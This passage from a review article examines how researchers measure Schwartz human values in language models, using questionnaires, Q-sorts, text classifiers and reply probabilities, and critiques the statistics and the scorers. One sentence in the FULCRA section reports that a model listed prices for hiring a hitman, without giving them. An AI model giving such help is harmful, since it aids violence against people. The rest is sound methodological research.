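Four of the 12 pairs have a clear positive correlation, three are close to zero and five are clearly negative. The average is 0.02. Some opposing values are positively correlated, contrary to Schwartz's theory, as with stimulation and security (+0.28) and self-direction and conformity (+0.20). Hadar-Shoval and colleagues list the negative correlation between benevolence and conformity among the results that agree with Schwartz's model, although the two values are neighbours in his theory. The table contains a few of the expected relations, such as the negative correlation between hedonism and tradition (−0.54), but the correlations as a whole do not form a circle.

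Centring complicates the reading of any such table, because it lowers the correlations even if the values are unrelated. Suppose that *k* centred scores add up to zero for every respondent and each has the same variance *s*². The variance of their sum is then zero, so

0 = *k s*² + *k*(*k* − 1) *s*² *r̄*,

where *r̄* is the average correlation between two values. Solving for it gives *r̄* = −1/(*k* − 1), which is −0.11 for ten values and −0.06 for 19. The average of all 45 correlations in the table is −0.08, close to this prediction. The match is not exact because the ten values have different numbers of items and different variances.

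Centring alone would produce a correlation of about −0.11 between values, so researchers should compare correlations with that figure rather than with zero. A weak negative correlation between opposite values is therefore not evidence of conflict. But centring cannot explain the correlation of −0.47 between self-direction and stimulation.

The small number of models is a more serious problem. As with the study's figures for Cronbach's alpha, the 40 cases contain little more information than four. With only four independent cases, two unrelated, normally distributed measures are equally likely to have any correlation from −1 to +1, so half of such pairs would show a correlation stronger than 0.5, positive or negative. The published significance tests treat the 40 cases as independent, which makes the correlations look far more certain than they are. The negative results are just as uncertain,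 so the table does not support a circle across models but cannot rule one out.

The factor analyses by Hadar-Shoval and colleagues cannot show whether model answers reproduce the circle of human values, because the team fitted a separate factor model for each value. Such a model tests whether the items for one value belong together, not how different values relate. The results of that test were mixed. Achievement, hedonism and stimulation have three items each, and a factor model with three loadings can always reproduce the three correlations between them, so these values could not fail the test. The analysis for benevolence did not produce a solution. Of the other six values, conformity, security, tradition and self-direction met all the team's criteria for a good fit, while power and universalism did not.

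A proper test across models would need many more of them, ideally from different developers. Zhang and Han's SVS data from 30 models would allow a first attempt, though several models from one company might count as little more than one respondent.

### Sorting statements instead of rating them

Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, tested the structure of values in newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. They used a Q-sort, in which respondents sort statements into columns from least to most important, with a fixed number of places in each column. Respondents cannot rate everything highly, which removes the tendency to agree that affects ordinary ratings.

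The team wrote 140 moral statements and labelled each with a main value from Schwartz's 19. Thirty-five people living in 22 countries sorted the statements into nine columns, with eight places in each of the two outermost columns and 28 in the middle. Twelve models from four families instead ranked all 140 statements, and a program divided each ranking into the same columns. Each model ranked the statements ten times at each of two temperatures, which gave 240 sorts.

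Zheng and colleagues used a three-dimensional map of human values instead of Schwartz's circle. They correlated the people with one another and found three shared viewpoints, which they call Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty and Accountability. Each statement's positions in the three viewpoints are its coordinates on the human map. For a model, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which the runs differ, to the ten runs at one temperature. This also gave each statement three coordinates. They then rotated the two maps onto each other and calculated φ, the correlation between the matched coordinates. A second measure, ρ, is the rank correlation between the distances between statements on the two maps.

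The table shows the results at temperature 0 for selected models. Stability is the average correlation between two runs of the same model.

| Model | Stability | φ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1.00 | Undefined | Undefined |

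Every model's map agreed only weakly with the human map. Because rotation finds the best possible match, even unrelated maps with this many points would have a φ of roughly 0.1, so the lowest scores are no better than chance. Newer models did not do consistently better than older ones. GPT-3.5, for example, had a φ of 0.28, higher than GPT-5.2's. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model can be very stable without organising values as people do, and that a reasonable overall score can hide poor agreement for particular groups of values.

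However, the human map comes from differences in outlook between people, while a model's map comes from random differences between runs of the same model. A model with firm priorities would produce almost the same order each time, leaving only noise to map. Consistent with this, among the nine models with a defined score at temperature 0, the more stable ones tended to have a lower φ (a rank correlation of −0.75). Two Qwen models gave identical rankings in every run, so they had no map. A low φ therefore doesn't mean that a model lacks a human-like order of priorities.

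The team also compared each model's average order directly with the three human viewpoints, which avoids this problem. The correlation with the closest viewpoint was still low, with a median of 0.14 and a maximum of 0.33. Rozen and colleagues found correlations above 0.8, but they compared averages for 19 values, including unpopular ones like power. Ordering 140 separate moral statements is much harder, and models may not be able to do it reliably in one answer. When Zheng and colleagues reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1, its average order at temperature 0 correlated at only 0.10 with its order under the original wording. To match the human procedure more closely, researchers could have each model sort a smaller set of statements in 35 different roles, then look for shared viewpoints among the roles as the team did among people.

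## Reading Schwartz values from what models write

People usually ask chatbots for advice, explanations and drafts, and rarely to rate portraits or sort moral statements, so a model's values would affect them mainly through what it writes. Some researchers therefore let models answer questions in their own words, then use a classifier or a second language model to assign Schwartz values to the text. This method has no questionnaire items, so a model cannot raise its scores by agreeing with all of them. But scoring errors can look like features of the model that wrote the text.

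Early scorers counted words linked to each value, as in the personal values dictionary that Ponizovskiy and colleagues published in 2020. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses a short diary entry to show how this can fail. The writer finds some money, hands it to a police officer and later hears that a classmate's goal is to become a pilot. The dictionary counts "money" towards power and "goal" towards self-direction, although giving money away is no sign of a wish for power and the goal is the classmate's. Newer scorers use language models to judge the meaning of a sentence or a whole answer.

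### Labelling a whole response

In *Value FULCRA*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023) built FULCRA, a dataset of model answers with Schwartz labels. They used 2,500 questions that testers had written to provoke harmful answers, and two answers to each from open models. Each answer has a score for each of the ten basic values, which is +1 if the answer supports the value, −1 if it works against it and 0 if there is no clear connection.

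GPT-4 first labeled each answer on 58 narrower value items under five different prompts, and the team took the majority label. When the five results were too inconsistent, three annotators with master's degrees in psychology chose the label. In a trial on 200 answers, GPT-4's labels under different prompts agreed about as well as the three annotators' labels did, at around 0.72 for the ten values. This shows that GPT-4 is consistent, but it can also make the same mistake under all five prompts. The dataset grew from 5,000 answers to 20,000 in the published version, *Value FULCRA* (2024).

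One question in the FULCRA dataset is how much hitmen cost. A model that warned that hiring one is illegal received +1 for conformity, security and benevolence. Another model listed prices and received −1 for conformity and security, but +1 for achievement. Achievement here seems to mean completing the task rather than seeking personal success. Yao and colleagues found that the dataset's answers supported achievement even more often than security or benevolence. This does not contradict the low achievement scores in the 2023 questionnaire study, because on FULCRA a model can score for achievement just by being helpful.

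Yao and colleagues then trained several language models to reproduce the labels. Each scorer receives a value's definition, the question and the answer, and runs once for each of the ten values. The best version, built on Llama 2 7B, matched 83.2% of the test labels. Its accuracy was 96.3% for tradition but only 71.6% for security and 63.0% for benevolence. The high figures are probably for values that seldom appear, because a scorer that always outputs 0 would usually be right about those. This would also explain why five scorers of very different sizes all reached 93.5% to 94.4% on hedonism. The best scorer is therefore least accurate on some of the values that matter most in a chatbot's answers.

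The team used this scorer on new answers to 500 provocative questions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored higher than Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 13B on security, conformity, benevolence and universalism. The two GPT models also scored higher on a separate safety rating. On questions like these, the value scores mostly distinguish models that refuse from models that comply, and they give little evidence of how a model would advise someone on a career or a family dispute. The labels are also open to doubt, since few of those that Han and colleagues checked for Value Portrait passed the check.

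### Averaging short statements

Ye and colleagues call their method generative psychometrics for values. It can score a text of any length, in four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 Turbo splits the text into short statements, which the team calls perceptions. Each should express one value-laden idea and make sense on its own.
2. ValueLlama, a version of Llama 3 8B that the team trained for this purpose, estimates the probability that a statement is relevant to a given value.
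3. If that probability is above 0.5, ValueLlama estimates how likely the statement is to support the value, to oppose it or to do neither without more context.
4. The scores for each value are averaged over all the statements that have one.

For a statement *s* and a value *v*, the score is

score(*s*, *v*) = *p*(support) − *p*(oppose).

A statement gets no score for a value, and so doesn't affect the average, if it is irrelevant to that value or if its most likely direction is neither support nor opposition.

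Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job and open a bakery, and a model replies: "It's your life, so choose work that means something to you. Save six months' income before you resign, though, and don't stake everything on an exciting idea. Talk to your partner too, because they'll share the risk." The table shows how the method might score this answer.

| Statement | Value | *p*(relevant) | *p*(support) | *p*(oppose) | Score |
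|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People should choose work that is meaningful to them | Self-direction | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.01 | +0.92 |
| People should save money before they resign | Security | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.02 | +0.90 |
| It is unwise to stake everything on an exciting idea | Security | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.04 | +0.82 |
| It is unwise to stake everything on an exciting idea | Stimulation | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.78 | −0.70 |
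| People should consider a partner who shares their risk | Benevolence | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.02 | +0.88 |
| People should consider a partner who shares their risk | Conformity | 0.30 | – | – | None |

The answer's profile is +0.92 for self-direction, +0.88 for benevolence, +0.86 for security and −0.70 for stimulation, with no score for the other six values. Security comes third, although half of the statements support it. If the model added ten more sentences about savings, each scoring 0.86, the security score would not change. The average shows how clearly a text supports a value when the value comes up, but not how much of the text is about it. Unlike a centred questionnaire score, it therefore doesn't measure relative importance.

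The effect appears in the 791 blogs Ye and colleagues used to test the method. Male bloggers averaged 0.63 for power and 0.59 for universalism, even though people usually rank power near the bottom on questionnaires. Conformity was the only value with a negative average, at about −0.42 for both men and women. This is likely because bloggers seldom write about power but are favourable when they do, and mention rules mostly to complain about them.

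Ye and colleagues checked the steps separately. Trained annotators agreed in over 85% of cases that the extracted statements met the team's criteria, such as making sense on their own and covering everything value-laden in the text. The team tested ValueLlama on 200 held-out questionnaire items expressing 50 values absent from the model's training data. ValueLlama judged relevance correctly in 90.0% of cases and direction in 91.5%, compared with 79.8% and 87.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. Since 146 of the 200 items support their value, always answering "supports" would get 73% of the directions right. Questionnaire items are also short and clear, so accuracy may be lower on statements taken from a long, qualified answer.

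The evidence that the final scores measure a writer's values is weaker. Ye and colleagues compared the blog scores with those from the personal values dictionary and found almost no correlation (0.04 to 0.09) for the four higher-order values. This may be mostly due to errors in the dictionary's scores, given its mistakes with the diary, but it leaves little independent support for the new method. A better test would compare bloggers' scores with their own answers to a PVQ.

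The team also applied the method to 17 language models, which answered questions written to bring out each value. Across the models, the correlations between values were closer to Schwartz's circle than those from questionnaires, which were almost all positive. However, Ye and colleagues suggest that ValueLlama has learned how the values relate and that this affects its scores. If it tends to give universalism a high score whenever a statement supports benevolence, the two values will correlate regardless of which model wrote the text. Part of the circle may therefore come from ValueLlama rather than from the 17 models.

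### Detectors trained on people's labels

A third kind of scorer learns from texts that people have labelled. Most of these scorers come from ValueEval, a series of competitions. The 2023 task used arguments, each consisting of a conclusion, a premise and whether the premise is for or against the conclusion. The 2024 task, described in Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), used about 3,000 news articles and political manifestos in eight languages. Annotators marked which of the 19 refined values each sentence expresses and whether the sentence presents the value as attained or constrained.

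The detector's input is usually one sentence and its output is a yes or no for each of the 19 values. Researchers measure accuracy with F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of the detector's labels that are correct) and recall *R* (the share of the correct labels that it finds):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for all the values, so a rare value counts as much as a common one. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) reports that the best English entry in 2024 had a macro-F1 of about 0.28. If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 0.28 means that 72% of the labels the detector assigns are wrong and that it misses 72% of the correct ones.

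Much of the difficulty comes from rare labels. About half of the sentences express no value, and only 0.24% of all sentences express humility. A detector seldom gives a rare value a probability above 0.5, the usual threshold for assigning a label. Yeste and Rosso raised the macro-F1 of a standard detector from 0.282 to 0.315 by choosing a better threshold, and a combination of several detectors reached 0.332.

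Giving larger language models the value definitions is not enough to make them label values accurately. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026), the best of three models with 12 to 123 billion parameters had a macro-F1 of 0.241, while a far smaller trained detector reached 0.314. The detector had the advantage of training on some 45,000 sentences labelled in the same way, and the comparison does not include the strongest current models. The amount of text given to the scorer also matters. With the whole document instead of one sentence, the same detector's score rose by 0.025, but the score of the 72-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, fell by 0.044. For chatbot answers, a comparable choice is whether to give the scorer the user's question as well.

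Most English detectors ignore whether a value is attained or constrained, so they count both "The new law keeps the streets safe" and "The new law has made the streets dangerous" as societal security. They measure how often a text mentions a value but not whether the text supports it. Generative psychometrics measures support but not frequency. Comparing priorities requires knowing both how many statements concern each value and what share of them support it. It is also unclear how well detectors trained on news and manifestos work on a chatbot's advice, because their published accuracy was measured on the same kinds of text they were trained on.

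### Values in story morals

In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) compared the values in texts that people and models wrote for the same task. They took plot summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries, translated each into 14 languages and asked three readers of each version for the moral of the story, which gave 588 human morals. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote another 392, under a prompt to respond as a native speaker from the readers' country. The same two models then judged whether each moral involved each of the ten basic values.

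GPT-4o found none of the ten values in 35.9% of the human morals, but in only 2.6% of the models' morals. Gemini found none in 4.8% of the human morals and 0.1% of the models'. The table shows the percentage of morals in which each scorer found a value.

| Value | GPT-4o scores: people | GPT-4o scores: GPT-4o | GPT-4o scores: Gemini | Gemini scores: people | Gemini scores: GPT-4o | Gemini scores: Gemini |
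|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 17.3 | 44.9 | 24.0 | 65.1 | 73.0 | 70.4 |
| Self-direction | 16.2 | 42.9 | 33.2 | 42.0 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| Benevolence | 12.9 | 33.2 | 26.5 | 29.3 | 41.3 | 38.8 |
| Universalism | 13.9 | 29.1 | 17.3 | 25.5 | 39.8 | 36.2 |
| Achievement | 3.6 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 14.3 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Hedonism | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9.2 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Power | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

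People often wrote morals that give no particular advice, such as "Fate takes strange paths" or "Even experienced detectives can make mistakes". The models tended to write explicit lessons about justice, courage or sacrifice. Wu and Piper conclude that models favour widely shared values and neglect less popular ones such as power, achievement and hedonism. The table supports this for power and hedonism, but in three of the four comparisons the models mentioned achievement more often than people did.

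The choice of scorer makes a large difference. GPT-4o identified security in 17.3% of the human morals and Gemini in 65.1%, a much wider gap than the one between people and models under either scorer. GPT-4o assigned an average of 0.8 values to each human moral, and Gemini assigned 2.4. The two scorers still agreed on 85.3% of all the yes-or-no decisions. This is about as high as their agreement could be given how many more values Gemini assigned, so nearly all the disagreements must be values that Gemini assigned and GPT-4o did not. Wu and Piper likewise think the scorers differ mainly in how much evidence they require.

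A percentage from one scorer therefore means little by itself, and it is safer to compare texts that the same scorer has labelled. Even then, the result can depend on the scorer. GPT-4o detected security in its own morals almost twice as often as in Gemini's, whereas Gemini detected it about equally often in both. GPT-4o may detect a value more readily in its own style of writing, although its morals could also be closer to its threshold for counting a value as present.

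Filtering the human morals may have widened the gap between people and models. To keep out text written with AI, Wu and Piper discarded about 12% of the human answers for being too similar to the models' answers, and collected new ones. Some of the discarded morals may have been written without AI, and keeping those would have made people look more like the models. Wu and Piper found that restoring the discarded answers did not change their results on similarity of meaning, but the effect on the value counts remains unknown.

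### When a text only mentions a value

A text can mention a value without supporting it. A chatbot might write, "Your parents may care about tradition, but you don't have to marry the person they choose." This sentence mentions tradition but supports self-direction. A word count would probably assign it to tradition, and so might a detector that checks only whether a value is present. ValueLlama should detect the opposition to tradition, provided that the first step keeps the two halves of the sentence together.

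Some recent studies warn the scorer about this problem in its instructions. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), the scorer judges whether a response expresses a value through its intent, actions or attitudes, and phrases like "I value" are not sufficient. The scale runs from "Strongly Opposes" to "Strongly Aligns". *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 6 for each of the 19 values and tells the scorer to rate only recommendations, actions, trade-offs and reasoning. A text that merely names a value should usually get a 1 or 2. Without this rule, a model that has been told which values to express could raise its score by repeating their names. But the 1-to-6 scale doesn't distinguish opposition to a value from its absence, so a text that attacks tradition and a text unrelated to it could both get a 1 for tradition.

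The values a text clearly supports may not be those of the model that wrote it. For example, the model may have been writing a speech for a greedy character, summarising a religious argument or helping a user with a plan the user had already chosen.

Yeste and Rosso (2026) warn in *Beyond Independent Labels* that detecting a value in a text is not evidence that a person holds it, and the same caution applies to models. The values detected also depend on the question, since almost any model will write about security when a user asks about savings. A fair comparison therefore requires asking every model the same questions, which studies that count values in real conversations cannot do.

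### Confusing neighbouring values

Scorers also need to tell similar values apart. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each basic value. Each model read a text and the names of the ten values, without definitions, and listed the three that fitted best. Across 20 models, the right value came first in 68.3% of cases and was among the three in 89.2%. The best model, Gemma 4 26B, put the right value first in 85.9% of cases.

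The table shows the most frequent confusions for which the team gives rates in both directions.

| Correct value | Value the models chose | Share of texts | Share in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

Models often misclassify a demand for equal treatment as being about kindness, or a text about following rules as being about the safety those rules provide. About half of all errors were between neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle, twice the share expected by chance, and only 6.4% were between opposite values.

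Some of these errors might reflect texts that express two values. Two people labelled every text, and they chose the same value for only 62.4% of them. But the models' accuracy rose only to 70.6% on the 611 texts for which both people had confirmed the correct label, and the main confusions remained.

One-sided confusions distort a profile even when a researcher averages over many texts. If *n*(*a*) is the number of texts that express value *a*, and *C*(*a*, *b*) is the share of them that the scorer labels *b*, then

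expected number of texts labelled *b* = Σ *n*(*a*) · *C*(*a*, *b*), summed over all values *a*.

Suppose a model writes 100 texts that express universalism and 100 that express benevolence. The 20 models recognised 47.5% of universalism texts and mistook 29.5% for benevolence. They recognised 81.8% of benevolence texts and mistook 2.9% for universalism. At these rates, a scorer would count about 111 texts for benevolence (81.8 + 29.5) and 50 for universalism (47.5 + 2.9), so the writer would seem to favour benevolence by more than two to one. A researcher who knows the error rates can correct the counts, but only if the rates are the same for the new texts.

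Results on ordinary writing may well be worse. To build the test, Chetvergov and colleagues had ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini label 43,165 texts, and the two models agreed on only about a third of them. The team chose its 1,000 test texts from that third, preferring those with the highest scores, so ordinary writing is probably harder to label.

Error rates also differ between scorers. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while Gemma 4 26B made far fewer such errors. Two studies that used different scorers could therefore find different profiles in the same answers. This makes STONIC's comparison of five scorers useful for judging whether written answers match a questionnaire.

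## Whether questionnaire answers match choices and written answers

A questionnaire profile is useful mainly if it predicts the model's other behavior, such as which option it picks when values conflict or what it advises a user to do. The two dilemmas that Hadar-Shoval and colleagues used in 2023 were too easy to show whether it does. Later teams have made larger comparisons.

### The same situation rated, decided and answered

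Chetvergov and colleagues designed STONIC to compare several kinds of answer to the same situation. They took 5,144 situations from four existing collections: 104 from Value Portrait, 3,000 conflicts over the use of AI (AIRiskDilemmas), 1,360 everyday dilemmas (DailyDilemmas) and 680 moral choices without an agreed answer (MoralChoice). Each situation comes with ready-made responses, five in Value Portrait and two in the other collections. The models dealt with every situation in three ways:

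- **Rating:** the model reads one response at a time and states how similar it is to its own thoughts, using six phrases like those of the PVQ.
- **Choice:** the model sees two responses and picks the one closer to what it would do or endorse. Every pair appears in both orders.
- **Free answer:** the model sees no responses and writes what should be done and why.

The models also filled in the PVQ-40. The team tested 35 configurations, each pairing an open-weight model with a fixed prompt format and settings. Twenty used instruction-tuned models and 15 used base models, all at temperature 0.

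A model's ratings, choices and written answers can differ widely, as GLM-4.7-Flash's did for a Value Portrait situation about divorce. The model gave its highest rating to advice about personal growth and a support network. When it had to choose between two responses at a time, it preferred a different response over each of the other four, regardless of which was shown first. Its free answer recommended a divorce attorney and a plan for regaining control.

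To test whether ratings predict choices, the team gave each pair of responses 1 point if the model chose the one it had rated higher, 0 if it chose the other and 0.5 if the ratings were equal. They averaged the points within each collection, then across the four collections, and subtracted 0.5, the result expected by chance. Only 17 configurations gave enough usable ratings and choices. All 17 scored above chance in every collection.

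Ten of the 17 models met all the study's criteria, including usable answers to at least 80% of the items in each collection. All ten were instruction-tuned, and their median effect was 0.228, so the average score per pair was about 0.73. The other seven also had significant positive effects but were excluded because of missing answers.

A score of 0.73 understates the relation if a model often rates two responses equally. If *t* is the share of ties and *a* is the share of the remaining pairs in which the model chooses the response it rated higher, then

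average score = (1 − *t*) · *a* + *t* / 2.

Ties made up 30% of pairs, so a score of 0.73 means the model chose the response it had rated higher in 83% of the others. Ratings are therefore a fairly good guide to choices between the same responses.

Base models mostly gave too few usable ratings to compare with their other answers. Thirteen of the 15 gave practically none, one gave usable ratings 0.5% of the time, and Granite 3.3 8B did so 33% of the time. However, four Qwen base models answered nearly every choice question, and 14 of the 15 base models wrote free answers almost every time. Base models are therefore missing from the ten successful configurations because they did not follow the rating format, and their absence does not show that instruction tuning made ratings and choices consistent. Tuning did not guarantee usable answers either, since Phi-3 Medium failed at both ratings and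 choices.

### Four different profiles

Comparing value profiles requires labels for the responses and the free answers. For its main analysis, the team used Ye and colleagues' method, in which ValueLlama scores statements extracted from the text. The table ranks the average scores for each kind of answer. Because some answers are missing, the averages cover different numbers of configurations.

| Value | PVQ-40 (14) | Ratings (18) | Choices (23) | Free answers (34) |
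|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Hedonism | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Stimulation | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Achievement | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Tradition | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Power ranks low and benevolence high in every column. Conformity changes rank the most, from ninth on the questionnaire to the top three in the other columns. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because a model may answer that it is unlike someone who values obedience and still advise a user to obey the law.

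The team also calculated the rank correlation between the ten values' scores within each configuration.

| Comparison | Configurations | Median correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 17 | 0.733 | −0.38 to 0.95 |
| Choices and free answers | 23 | 0.503 | 0.13 to 0.70 |
| Ratings and free answers | 18 | 0.436 | −0.48 to 0.66 |
| PVQ-40 and free answers | 14 | 0.037 | −0.18 to 0.46 |

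Ratings and choices correlate highly, but both profiles come from the same ready-made responses with the same value labels, so a labelling error affects both in the same way and makes them look more alike. The other correlations don't have this advantage, because free answers are new texts with their own labelling errors.

In a stricter test, Chetvergov and colleagues asked whether two profiles from the same situation resemble each other more than profiles from randomly paired situations do. They measured resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 for profiles with the same proportions. The similarity between rating and free-answer profiles was higher when both came from the same situation, but by a median of only 0.07. The response a model endorses in a situation is therefore a poor predictor of the values its written answer will express there, at least as ValueLlama scores them.

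The strongest result was that all 17 configurations that met the criteria preferred their own free answers to ready-made responses. The team paired each free answer with the ready-made responses and asked the model to choose, once in each order. A comparison counted +1 if the model picked its own answer both times, −1 if it picked the other response both times and 0 if its choice changed with the order. The median score was 0.79, which a model would get if, for example, it chose its own answer both times in 85% of comparisons and the other response both times in 6%.

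This consistency may have little to do with values. A model's own answer addresses the whole situation in its usual style, while many of the ready-made responses briefly describe an action. A fairer test would offer the model two answers in its own style that support different values.

Option order also affected the choices of all 18 configurations that qualified for that test. Ministral 8B chose the first option about 66% of the time, while Llama 3 8B chose it 39%.

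### Five scorers, one set of answers

The team scored the free-text answers in five ways to see how much the profiles depended on the scorer. Three used a detector built on DeBERTa, a small language model, to identify the 19 refined values. Another used a scorer trained on FULCRA.

To check the scorers, three people labelled 200 of the free answers. Their agreement was moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.415, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The last column of the table shows how likely a scorer is to score a value that most of the three people found in a text above a value that most of them did not find there, so 0.5 is chance. A dash marks methods without a published figure.

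| Scoring method | Answers with any value score | Values active per answer | Leading values | Match with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted statements, ValueLlama | 53.1% | 0.97 | Benevolence, security, conformity | 0.585 |
| Extracted statements, DeBERTa | 96.3% | 0.24 | Universalism, security, conformity | 0.784 |
| Separate sentences, DeBERTa | 97.1% | 0.31 | Security, conformity, benevolence | – |
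| Whole answer, DeBERTa | 97.1% | 0.78 | Security, conformity, benevolence | – |
| FULCRA scorer | 97.1% | 3.50 | Benevolence, security, self-direction | 0.893 (91 answers) |

ValueLlama, the scorer used for the main profiles, matched human judgments least well. Chetvergov and colleagues note that it measures whether a text supports or opposes a value, not just whether the value is present, so the comparison puts it at a disadvantage. But it also missed explicit value statements in all eight audited answers where it found no value and DeBERTa found a strong one. The FULCRA scorer marks too many values, with several in almost every answer and the top two nearly tied.

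No configuration met the team's conditions for claiming that a model has the same value profile in its ratings, choices and free answers, because too many scores were blank. The conditions required usable value scores for 80% of the situations in each collection, but ValueLlama gave no score to 46.9% of the free answers. The missing scores leave open whether the profiles differ.

Changing the scorer can also lower a correlation as much as changing the task. When ValueLlama and DeBERTa scored the same extracted statements, the median correlation between the resulting profiles was 0.39, slightly below the 0.436 between ratings and free answers.

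The same problem affects the result for the PVQ-40. For ten values, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / 990,

where *d* is the difference between a value's two ranks. Applied to the average ranks for the PVQ-40 and the free answers, the formula gives Σ *d*² = 140 and ρ = 0.15. Universalism alone contributes 49 of the 140. It is second on the questionnaire but ninth in the free answers, where ValueLlama rarely detected it. DeBERTa put universalism first when it scored the same statements. Moving universalism to first place in the free answers, with the other values in their existing order, would reduce the sum to 86 and raise ρ to 0.48.

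The median of 0.037 is weak evidence that questionnaire answers and written answers have nothing in common. It could reflect one badly measured value, though Didenko and colleagues cite it as showing virtually no agreement. The PVQ-40 items also have no matching situations, so the two sets of answers differ in subject matter as well as form.

### The probability of value-laden replies

Another way to avoid scoring free text is to calculate how likely a model is to write a reply whose values are already known. Song, Choi and colleagues, in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, did this with the questions and replies of Value Portrait. Instead of asking models to rate the replies, as Han and colleagues had, they presented only the question and read off the probability of each reply. For a value *v*,

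score of *v* = average over questions of [average of log *P*(reply | question) for the replies linked to *v*].

The average covers only questions with at least one reply linked to the value. Eight open models also filled in the PVQ-40 and PVQ-21. The table gives the rank correlations between the profiles.

| Model | PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 | PVQ-40 and reply probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.88 | 0.10 |
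| Gemma 3 27B | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.85 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Mean | 0.74 | 0.31 |

The mean for the PVQ-21 and the reply probabilities was 0.28, so the two questionnaires agreed with each other much better than either agreed with the probabilities. In all eight models, power ranked higher and hedonism lower in the reply probabilities than on the PVQ-40.

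The larger model in each family agreed more closely with its questionnaire profile, although the difference for GPT-OSS was negligible. The mean correlation was 0.44 for the four larger models and 0.18 for the four smaller ones. If this trend holds for today's leading models, which are probably much larger, the overall average of 0.31 may underestimate their agreement.

Song and colleagues also analysed individual items and found that, on the PVQ-40, the value an item measures accounted for 53% of the variance in a model's ratings, compared with 23% expected by chance. The value accounted for only about 4% of the variance in the reply probabilities, which is the chance level. So models that rate all the benevolence items similarly do not consistently favour benevolent replies.

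A reply's probability depends on much more than the values it expresses. Suppose two replies have an average log-probability of −1.5 per token, but one has 40 tokens and the other 60. Their totals are −60 and −90, so the longer reply scores lower only because of its length. The gap between the methods remained when the analysis used averages per token instead of totals. But the scores for different values still come from different sets of questions, and unusual wording can make a reply improbable. This noise could hide a preference for certain values.

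### Whether the items give themselves away

Song and colleagues attribute the gap to how easy it is to tell what the questionnaire items measure. A model can identify an item about helping others as a measure of benevolence, then give the answer its training has favoured. To test this, they gave seven of the models items paired with value definitions and asked whether each item measures the value it was paired with. The mean F1 score was 0.69 for the PVQ-40 and 0.72 for the PVQ-21, but 0.09 for Value Portrait.

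Many of the links between replies and values in Value Portrait may be due to chance, and a model cannot recognise a link that does not exist. The low figure for Value Portrait therefore cannot be attributed solely to items that conceal their purpose.

A more direct test used PVQ-40 items rewritten to describe concrete behaviour without words that reveal the value. The share of variance explained by an item's value fell from 53% to 43% on average, but it fell in only five of the eight models (*p* = .078). The rewriting hid the values only slightly, since the models' F1 for recognising them fell only from 0.70 to 0.63. Agreement with the Value Portrait profiles rose, as the explanation predicts.

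Four matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models gave further support. Tuning raised the share of variance explained by the value an item is meant to measure from 42% to 61% on the original items, but the share stayed at about 45% on the rewritten items. The difference had the same direction in all four pairs, which is suggestive, but four pairs are too few to be conclusive (*p* = .0625).

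Tuning also raised questionnaire scores for socially approved values and traits in 11 of 12 comparisons, but raised the corresponding Value Portrait scores in seven. The values that changed on Value Portrait were similar across the four pairs, so tuning did affect the reply probabilities, but its effects did not match the changes in questionnaire scores.

The two methods also gave different results when the team told models to answer as men, women, younger or older people, or members of four other groups. Changes on the PVQ-40 resembled the value differences between these groups in the European Social Survey, with an average cosine similarity of 0.60. For reply probabilities, the average was −0.03. Similarity was positive for women (+0.62) and left-wing people (+0.65) and negative for men (−0.59) and right-wing people (−0.69). One would expect this pattern if any persona changed the probabilities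 in roughly the same direction, because the human differences for opposite groups point in opposite directions.

### Stated values and chosen actions

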